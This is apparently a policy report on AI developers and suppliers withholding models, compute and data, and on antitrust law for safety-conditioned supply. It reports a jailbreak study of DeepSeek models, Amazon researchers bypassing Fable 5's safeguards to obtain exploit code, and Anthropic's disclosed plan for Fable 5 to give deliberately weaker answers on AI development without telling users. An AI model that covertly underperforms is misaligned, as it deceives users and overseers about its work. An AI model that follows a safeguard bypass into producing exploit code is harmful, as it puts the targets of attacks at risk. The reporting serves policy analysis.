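Some evidence suggests that Chinese models have had weaker safeguards than American ones. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The gap is too large to dismiss, although the testers work for the government that imposed the controls and newer models may behave differently.

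The controls may not have caused the gap. DeepSeek may have cut safety work because it was short of chips, or it may have cared less about this kind of misuse from the start. Training a model to refuse malicious requests takes little compute compared with building the model, so a shortage of chips is not an obvious explanation.

Comparing Chinese labs before and after October 2022 wouldn't show whether the loss of chips changed their safety work, because other events could explain any difference. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and developers everywhere began to build more capable models and sell them to far more people. China introduced its own rules for generative AI in August 2023. Smuggling, rented capacity and repeated changes to the export rules also make it hard to know how short of compute a lab was at any given time.

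The choice of measure can reverse the result too. Suppose a lab gave safety 2% of its 100 units of compute before the controls and 3% of its 50 units afterwards. The share rose by half, which looks like greater caution, but its safety compute fell from 2 units to 1.5.

Researchers often handle this kind of problem by comparing the affected group with an unaffected one. If American labs also raised their safety share from 2% to 3% over the same years, the controls might explain none of the change at the Chinese lab. But the controls also affected American labs by holding back their competitors. If a more secure lead let American labs raise their share to 3% while the Chinese lab stayed at 2%, researchers using this comparison would wrongly conclude that the controls had made the Chinese lab less careful, when they had only made the American labs more careful.

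The November 2026 rule offers a better opportunity. Researchers could test models from several Chinese labs before the February deadline and again a year later, and compare labs that relied heavily on foreign data centres with labs that mostly used chips in China. Both groups face the same Chinese laws and American competitors, so the comparison would rule out some other explanations. The licences would complicate it, though, because US officials might approve the applicants they trust most. If those labs were also the most careful, the labs that lost their compute would look less safe even if losing it had not affected their safety.

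## The record: models and data withheld from rivals or released to a few

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a customer within days, and in a shortage it can sell the freed capacity to someone else. Most of the well-documented cases involve Anthropic, so they are a better guide to its choices than to the industry's. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from selling access to its Claude models, sometimes to businesses that compete with it.

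### Competitors cut off from Claude

Windsurf makes a tool that helps programmers write code with a choice of AI models. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, reports that in April 2025 Windsurf was earning about $100 million a year and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. Windsurf's default model was a version of Claude. In early June, about a month after reports that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed on the sale, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice.

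Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now Cognition's, Windsurf objected that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

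OpenAI's purchase then fell through. The software company Cognition announced on 14 July that it would buy Windsurf, and by 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was adding capacity from Amazon at the time, which may have helped, but the timing suggests the change of owner mattered more.

In the meantime, Windsurf bought Claude capacity from other providers, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Some users still left for competing tools. Anthropic lost Windsurf's payments, but compute was scarce, so it could sell the capacity to others. Some of the departing users may also have switched to Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. Neither company said the dispute was about safety.

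Both companies mentioned safety when Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code in the run-up to GPT-5's release, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard practice and helps to improve safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

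A supplier can therefore cut off a competitor's commercial access and still let it run safety tests, but the supplier also decides what counts as a test. If OpenAI sent Claude 10,000 coding problems and compared the answers with GPT-5's, OpenAI could use the results to measure GPT-5 or to improve it.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that xAI was a customer of Anthropic's customer, so a developer can be cut off even when it buys through an intermediary. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, didn't retaliate, and four months later it agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* calls this reversal ironic.

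### Companies with Chinese owners

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the Chinese government can force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services. It adds that they could use Claude to improve their own AI and then compete with firms from the United States and its allies. One way to improve a model like this is distillation, which means training it on another model's answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

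An Anthropic executive expected competitors to win some of the business lost to the ban, and the estimated cost was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The company's sales grew more than tenfold over the following year, so the ban's cost soon became small relative to its revenue.

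The excluded companies could use Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, but some wanted Claude anyway. The Financial Times found that the payments company Ant had given its staff Claude accounts through its Singapore business. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions and used software to hide their location. Other companies had foreign subsidiaries that accessed Claude through Microsoft's cloud.

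The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that these workarounds reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. Anthropic therefore had to find and close the accounts itself. For example, it checked the time zones of users' computers and targeted services that relay requests through foreign accounts. It also accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of using thousands of fake accounts to distil Claude. ByteDance and Alibaba both build strong models, so their apparent interest in Claude suggests that those models weren't good enough for every task.

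The bar depends on who owns a company, so a careful Chinese developer can't regain access by doing more safety work. The bar may also have moved some users to less safe models, given how poorly DeepSeek's models did in the US government's tests that month. But if it makes distillation harder, it slows developers whose models have weaker safeguards.

### Answers weakened in secret

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its strongest public model, on 9 June 2026. In a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as how to build the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would not tell users it was doing so. Anthropic argued that this would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

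Researchers and developers protested within hours. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the limits visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), but it did not say it would remove them.

Jeremy Howard, who heads a non-profit research group, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model at full strength for its own research, so the limits would widen its lead. A supplier that exempts itself looks more like it is excluding rivals than being cautious, but a developer that sincerely believed it was more careful than its competitors would also exempt itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

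Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of requests. At that rate, an outside tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have a 26% chance of triggering them at least once. A tester who asked mainly about AI development would trigger them much sooner, but would need an unrestricted version of the model to see that the answers were worse. Safety researchers also train models, so such limits could slow their work too.

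### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Two months before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic said that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that selected organisations would use Mythos to secure important software and that it had no plans to release the model to the public. Access to models this capable then widened in stages.

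| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations | Defensive security work only; up to $100 million of free use, then $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Each must first meet Anthropic's security requirements |
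| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 | Safeguards block dangerous cybersecurity requests and many harmless ones |
| 6 October | Security professionals who apply and qualify | Three levels of access, depending on their work |

The case for restricting access was that defenders needed a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By that month, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

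That number doesn't show how many attacks the programme prevented, since attackers might never have found most of the flaws. Finding a flaw also helps only once somebody fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing had become the bottleneck. Suppose the partners find 10,000 flaws and have two months of restricted access before the public gets an equally strong model. They could fix 6,000 in that time at a rate of 3,000 a month, but only 1,000 at a rate of 500 a month.

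Confidentiality terms initially limited what partners could tell other companies. Anthropic later relaxed them to let partners share their findings with outside security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*.

Besides providing free usage, Anthropic gave up two months of public sales of its best model. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks, because the company was already short of compute that spring.

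Singh raises the main competition objection in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'*, an article in the online publication ProMarket. It argues that courts could treat the programme as a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies agree to shut others out. For example, Google could use Mythos to secure its browser, while the makers of competing browsers couldn't. CrowdStrike, a large security company, got access when many smaller ones didn't.

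Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic gave all three access from the start, so its choice of partners doesn't suggest that it was trying to weaken its own competitors. Singh's examples concern the partners' smaller competitors. Anthropic had no obvious reason to harm these companies, but its choice of partners could still harm them.

That has since become less clear. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans software for flaws. It originally ran on models anyone could buy, but now runs on the restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A small security company that wants to compete with it must apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2. In Besanson's model, a provider gains from tiered access in this kind of arrangement.

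Banks were among those left out. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, but Payment Expert (2026) understood in May that the group included no European institution. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Banks have reason to welcome limits on a tool that criminals could use against them, even if they want it themselves.

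OpenAI wrote to the European Commission after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Payment Expert describes OpenAI as the company that allows hands-on experimentation. British banks still lacked Mythos in mid-July. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that a government adviser called this a reason for Britain to build its own AI capabilities. By mid-July the US government also had a say in which foreign organisations could use the model.

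The two levels of access now differ little for most purposes. The restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and they scored 75.3% and 74.6% on a test of scientific work. The difference matters mainly to people working in cybersecurity and biology, where Fable's safeguards apply.

Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity may also be short-lived. Its Mythos 5.2 model scored 76.3% on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, close to the 61.7% of its own previous model, Mythos 5.1, though the two developers' scores come from different tasks.

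### Licences on published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to withhold the model, but it can keep some through the licence. Since 2023, Meta's licence for its Llama models has required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Few companies other than Meta's biggest competitors are that large. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that a developer could use such licences to discriminate among its customers.

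Meta gives up little by including the clause, because companies of that size can usually build their own models. The clause also gives nobody a reason to do more safety work, because it applies based on how many users a company has, not how carefully the company uses the model.

Early Llama licences also forbade anyone to use the models' answers to improve other language models. In July 2024 Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1, but required anyone who released a model trained on Llama's answers to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Such a ban is hard to enforce once the weights are public, because Meta has no record of the requests a company makes when it runs Llama on its own computers. Anthropic, by contrast, can look for suspicious accounts when someone distils Claude.

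Some developers have moved from open to closed release. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, then offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as a hosted service. It published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept its strongest models closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Chinese developers now make many of the most widely used open-weight models, so an American developer that stops publishing weights withholds less than it would have in 2023.

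Keeping a model's weights private lets a developer fix the model's safeguards after someone finds a problem, which it can't do for copies that others have downloaded. But it also prevents outside safety researchers from examining the weights or retraining the model to test how robust its safeguards are.

### Data refused, and a data supplier dropped

In June 2025 Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to other developers, sued Anthropic for allegedly copying posts without a licence, which Anthropic disputes. The owner of a public website can't easily keep a developer from reading it, so a refusal to license often leads to a lawsuit over data the developer may already have used. If Reddit won, Anthropic might have to pay, but it could keep using a model trained on the posts unless the court ordered it to retrain or withdraw the model.

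An exclusive licence would affect competition more if the data had no close substitute. A developer that can't use one newspaper's archive can learn the same facts from other newspapers, but records of how engineers repair a particular machine may have only one source.

Scale AI, a data supplier, lost major customers after Meta bought a stake in it in June 2025, although it hadn't refused to supply them. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. A developer's orders for training data can reveal what it wants its next model to do, and both customers had reason to fear that Meta would find out. They could turn to other suppliers, such as Mercor, so even a prominent data supplier had little power over them.

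People who label data also write examples that teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that suddenly changes data suppliers may therefore delay its safety training as well as its work on new capabilities. Google and OpenAI haven't said whether this happened to them.

### The US order of June 2026

Governments can also cut off a developer's customers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, even one inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

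An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, so it had little to gain from a ban on Anthropic's best models.

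Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, to provide compute and staff for government testing, and to watch around the clock for reports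 of new bypasses. Some of these promises continued work it was already doing.

This is the clearest public case in which withholding led a developer to do more safety work. The pressure came from lost sales rather than a shortage of compute, so the case doesn't show what happens when a developer loses its chips. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and the risk of the government switching off its models at any time threatened that plan (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A developer with less at stake might have conceded less.

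It is much less clear that the extra work made anyone safer. If weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, attackers blocked by Fable 5 could use those models instead. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. If one coding request in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops about 100 harmless requests for every attack.

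The interruption cost Anthropic less than it might have, because subscribers were paying an introductory price for the new models that probably didn't cover the cost of running them. The longer-term losses could be larger and could extend to other American developers. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told Axios (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*) that customers can't rely on something that could be "switched off". Martin Chorzempa, who researches technology and national security, expected buyers to look for alternative suppliers and saw an advantage for open models, many of which are Chinese. If those models have weaker safeguards, repeated orders of this kind could make AI use less safe outside the United States.

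*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But Anthropic's competitors couldn't easily tell from its case how to avoid an order. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern, and an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which no developer can do for it.

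### The Pentagon and Anthropic's own restrictions

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon, over contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused to relax the terms, and in March 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in military work. In this case a large buyer punished a supplier for withholding certain uses of its model.

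The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use technology for all lawful purposes and that no supplier should interfere in the chain of command. Military Times reports that a group of former defence and security officials, including a former CIA head, objected that the label exists to protect the country from foreign adversaries.

Courts have since ruled differently on two versions of the label. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a federal judge struck one down in August, but that Anthropic was still fighting the other, which rests on a different law. On 25 September an appeals court upheld that second version by two votes to one.

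The majority found that the Pentagon had good reason to see a security risk. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. The judges also rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

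Anthropic lost defence business because of the label but gained other customers. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week the Pentagon imposed the label, many because they agreed with the company's position. With total revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic could hold out much more easily than a developer that depended on the military for half its sales.

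The military could replace Claude fairly easily. Lockheed Martin, a large weapons maker, expected little disruption because it didn't rely on any single model. OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military systems on the same day that President Trump and his defence secretary announced measures against Anthropic. OpenAI said it had sought similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

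Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of uses it considered dangerous, but whether OpenAI's models are put to those uses instead depends on how strict OpenAI's terms are and whether OpenAI enforces them. Other developers have also seen that a safeguard can lose them a customer. Suppose a restriction would reduce expected harm to the public by $300 million but lose the developer a contract worth $50 million in profit. The public would be better off with the restriction, but the developer would keep it only if it valued its principles or its other customers more than the contract.

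## Law and institutional design: can supply be made conditional on safety?

Conditional supply means selling an input only to buyers that meet stated safety requirements. Insurers do something similar when they refuse to cover a factory without sprinklers. For an AI supplier to do this, somebody must be able to check whether a buyer meets the requirements, and the supplier must learn the result. The supplier must also be willing to penalize a buyer that falls short, and the buyer must have no easy alternative source.

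A developer that cares only about money will comply if

chance of detection × chance that the supplier acts × cost of the penalty > cost of complying.

Suppose a supplier requires testing that costs $100 million, and being cut off by that supplier would cost the developer $2 billion. If the supplier would notice half of all breaches and act on 20% of those it noticed, the expected penalty for skipping the tests is $200 million, so the developer does the testing. If a second supplier could replace most of the capacity and reduce the loss to $400 million, the expected penalty falls to $40 million, and the developer skips the tests.

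A mild penalty can work better than a severe one because the supplier is more likely to impose it. If the chance of a complete cut-off were 2%, its expected cost to the developer would be $20 million. If the supplier would instead delay a delivery 80% of the time, and the delay would cost the developer $300 million, the expected cost would be $240 million.

Nobody can check whether SpaceX's customers meet Elon Musk's condition that they make their AI "good for humanity". Draft laws contain better tests. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a bill that two members of Congress circulated that month. It would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents. A supplier could put the same terms in its contracts without waiting for Congress. The supplier could easily check whether a developer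 had passed an audit, but not how good the audit was.

### Chipmakers, cloud companies and model providers

A chipmaker normally can't see how a chip is used after selling it. Sastry and colleagues therefore consider ways to build enforcement into the hardware. Designers could limit the connections between chips, so that a buyer couldn't join many small groups into one cluster big enough to train a leading model. They could also make chips that need remote authorisation to keep working, or that start a risky training run only if several parties approve. Some of these ideas still need basic research, and Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

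Chipmakers have built little of the technology needed to make supply conditional on safety. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that lets a data centre's owner confirm where its chips are. The software helps against smuggling but doesn't show how a developer tests its models. Nvidia opposes remote shut-off, and argued in August 2025 that a kill switch would help hackers. Its practical way to penalise a developer is to delay or refuse the next delivery. TSMC's customers have fewer alternatives than Nvidia's, but TSMC doesn't sell directly to most developers, so it would have to make chip designers pass the safety condition on to them.

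Cloud companies are better placed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules. A cloud company already knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. If a customer runs 10,000 H100 accelerators for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, the company can calculate, without reading any of the customer's data, that this comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is about three times the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

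But a customer could divide its work among four cloud companies, each of which would see fewer than 10^25 operations. Splitting a single training run this way is hard, though it is easier to run successive stages of training with different companies. The companies could catch this by sharing their records, but that would reduce customers' privacy and perhaps competition.

Governments have started to make cloud companies collect such information for other purposes. Under the November 2026 export rule, operators need to know where a large customer has its headquarters. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips if their use could seriously threaten national security. Officials could add a safety test to such a system, but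 neither measure contains one.

Model providers see the most, because every request passes through their computers, and they can suspend an account within days. Anthropic's Project Glasswing comes closest to meeting all four conditions. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, Anthropic could withdraw their access, and no other company sold an equally strong model for finding software flaws. But the terms covered how partners handled Anthropic's model, Mythos, and didn't require partners that build their own AI to make that AI safer.

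| Supplier | What it can observe | Likely penalty | Buyer's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Orders, and location if the buyer installs software | Later or smaller deliveries | Other chips, after rewriting software |
| Cloud company | Identity, number of chips and hours of use | Suspended capacity, if the contract allows it | Other clouds, often at a higher price |
| Model provider | Requests and answers | A suspended account | Other hosted models, or open weights a few months behind |

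These suppliers can't tell from their own records whether a developer tests its models well, but an outside evaluator could. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that frontier companies give independent evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access an employee has. A cloud company could require its largest customers to accept such an evaluator, who would tell the cloud company only whether the customer had met the agreed standard. Google could then set a safety condition for Anthropic, a competitor, without reading its confidential test results.

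Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute can concentrate power, expose commercial secrets and encourage buyers to evade it. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and giving those affected procedural safeguards, which could mean a right of appeal for a developer refused supply. They also note that some specialised models can be dangerous despite needing little compute, and conditions on large orders would miss those.

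### Offering inputs in return for restraint

A supplier can also reward a developer for being careful. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies deals in which the leader in a technology race shares knowledge with a laggard that agrees to stop racing. Its template is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections can get help with civilian nuclear power.

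An invented example shows why both sides might agree. A technology is worth $100 billion, the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race for it, and there is a 40% chance that a disaster destroys its value. The leader can then expect $48 billion and the laggard $12 billion. If the laggard stops and the leader takes more care, the chance of disaster falls to 10%. If the leader also promised the laggard $20 billion of the benefits, the leader could expect $72 billion and the laggard $18 billion.

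The deal is fragile if the leader offers knowledge in return for the laggard's cooperation. If that knowledge would give the laggard an even chance in a renewed race, the laggard could expect $30 billion from breaking the agreement, compared with $18 billion from keeping it. Rented compute is safer to offer because the leader can stop providing it, whereas the laggard keeps any knowledge it has gained.

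Cheaper compute is another possible reward. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough discount for one developer can make a race much safer, but that a small one can backfire, even if it goes to the more careful developer. Discounting only the compute used for safety might not prevent this, because the developer can move its own compute from safety to capabilities. If a developer uses 20 of its 100 units for safety and a supplier gives it another 10 for safety work, it can move 10 of its own units to capabilities. Safety still gets 20 units, while capabilities get 90 instead of 80. The supplier would have to require 30 units of safety work in total, and would need an auditor to confirm it.

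Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a matchmaker that helps labs pool compute, data and discoveries that complement each other. Pooling makes the labs more valuable but also speeds up the race, so the matchmaker charges a fee equal to the harm from the extra speed and spends it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The fee for each deal is

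fee = λ × e^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

The symbols mean:

- λ: how quickly safety research makes deployment safer
- τ: the time left before deployment
- D: the damage from an unsafe deployment
- k: the factor by which pooling multiplies the labs' combined value
- μ: how fast each lab's value is growing

Suppose two labs are each worth $1 trillion, their value grows by 20% a year, and pooling resources would raise it by 2%. They would gain $40 billion between them, and each would deploy about 0.1 years sooner. With λ at 0.2 a year, five years to go and possible damage of $1 trillion, the fee would be about $15 billion, so the labs would go ahead with the deal. If the possible damage were $3 trillion, the fee would be about $44 billion and they would decline.

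To stop labs from making deals without it, the matchmaker excludes any that do. In the first case, a lab that did this would save its half of the fee, about $7 billion, but lose nearly $13 billion for each later deal it missed.

Kapelko assumes that labs rarely cooperate directly because suitable deals are too costly to find, negotiate and check. That doesn't fit the market for compute, where Anthropic rents from both Google and SpaceX without a matchmaker. The scheme also depends on what the fees pay for. Some alignment research makes models more capable as well as safer, and Kapelko proves that if too much of it does both, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work. A matchmaker that excluded a lab on behalf of its competitors could also breach competition law.

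### When one supplier refuses alone

American law gives a single supplier a lot of freedom. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. Announcing such terms is close to making supply conditional.

A company with monopoly power has less freedom to refuse a sale. The Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement in the late 1970s and refused to sell lift tickets to its competitor, even at full price. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up sales and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason.

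The court narrowed this exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon had allegedly given competing phone companies poor access to its network. The court rejected the claim, partly because Verizon sold this access only under the compulsion of a 1996 law, and a regulator was already supervising the arrangement. The court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of what the law forbids.

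A dominant cloud company that ends a long and profitable relationship with a competing developer therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that never served the developer. This gives suppliers a reason to put safety conditions in the first contract rather than add them later, when they become worried. A court would probably also ask whether the supplier had a genuine business reason. Fear of being blamed for a customer's disaster could be such a reason, but a supplier would find it hard to rely on if it ignored the same danger in its own models.

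Most AI suppliers may not have monopoly power. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" and that concentration didn't seem to be a problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Nvidia, whose sales practices the Justice Department is investigating, has a much larger share of its market. A California law against monopolisation will provide another basis for lawsuits starting in 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

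European law is stricter with dominant companies. Its traditional test for refusals comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a much larger competitor to deliver its paper to subscribers' homes. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company must share such a service only if refusing would eliminate all competition from the firm asking for it, the refusal has no objective justification, and the service is indispensable. The publisher could use the post or shops instead, so it had no right to the delivery service.

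The court relaxed this test for digital platforms in its Android Auto ruling of February 2025. Google had refused to let an Italian app for finding and booking car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be illegal even if the app could survive without it. The company can justify refusing if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must make access possible within a reasonable time, and may charge a fair fee.

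Model providers and cloud companies also build services for others to use, so a dominant one would probably face the Android Auto test. Security would be a valid reason to refuse a customer that might damage the service itself. It is less clear that a provider could refuse because the customer might endanger outsiders.

An older case suggests that EU law might not let a dominant company restrict supply on safety grounds. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, made it harder for people who used other companies' nails to buy its cartridges, and argued that those nails were dangerous. An EU court rejected the argument in 1991. It noted that British law already dealt with dangerous products, and held that a dominant company shouldn't try to remove a competitor's product on its own initiative. A court might likewise reject a safety argument from a dominant chipmaker that refused to supply a competitor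 with an unsafe model, although few laws dealt with the dangers of frontier models until recently. The Legal 500 reports that the European Commission adopted new guidance on exclusion by dominant companies in 2026.

### When suppliers refuse together

A joint refusal would leave a careless developer with fewer alternatives, which is also why the law treats it more harshly. The Supreme Court considered a safety condition of this kind in *Radiant Burners* (1961). A trade association tested gas appliances, and gas companies allegedly refused to supply gas for any burner without the association's seal of approval. A burner maker complained that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors helped to run them. The court allowed its claim of an illegal boycott to go ahead.

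Courts have since become more willing to consider the reasons for a joint refusal, especially when the group lacks market power. A group that included Nvidia or the three largest cloud companies couldn't rely on a lack of market power.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that a judge may ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but may not accept the argument that competition itself is harmful. Suppliers that agreed to slow a race among developers would find it hard to defend their agreement without making that argument.

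Experts disagree about how far the ruling reaches. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the ruling arguably prevents officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Most of the group thought existing law could allow narrow safety cooperation. They opposed a special exemption but wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

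A pending lawsuit may clarify how far companies can coordinate on safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four, alleging an illegal agreement. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own. A chipmaker that publicly invited its competitors to adopt the same safety condition could face a similar claim, even if the companies never met.

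Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Cohere, a smaller developer, also objected to letting a few large companies write the rules behind a waiver.

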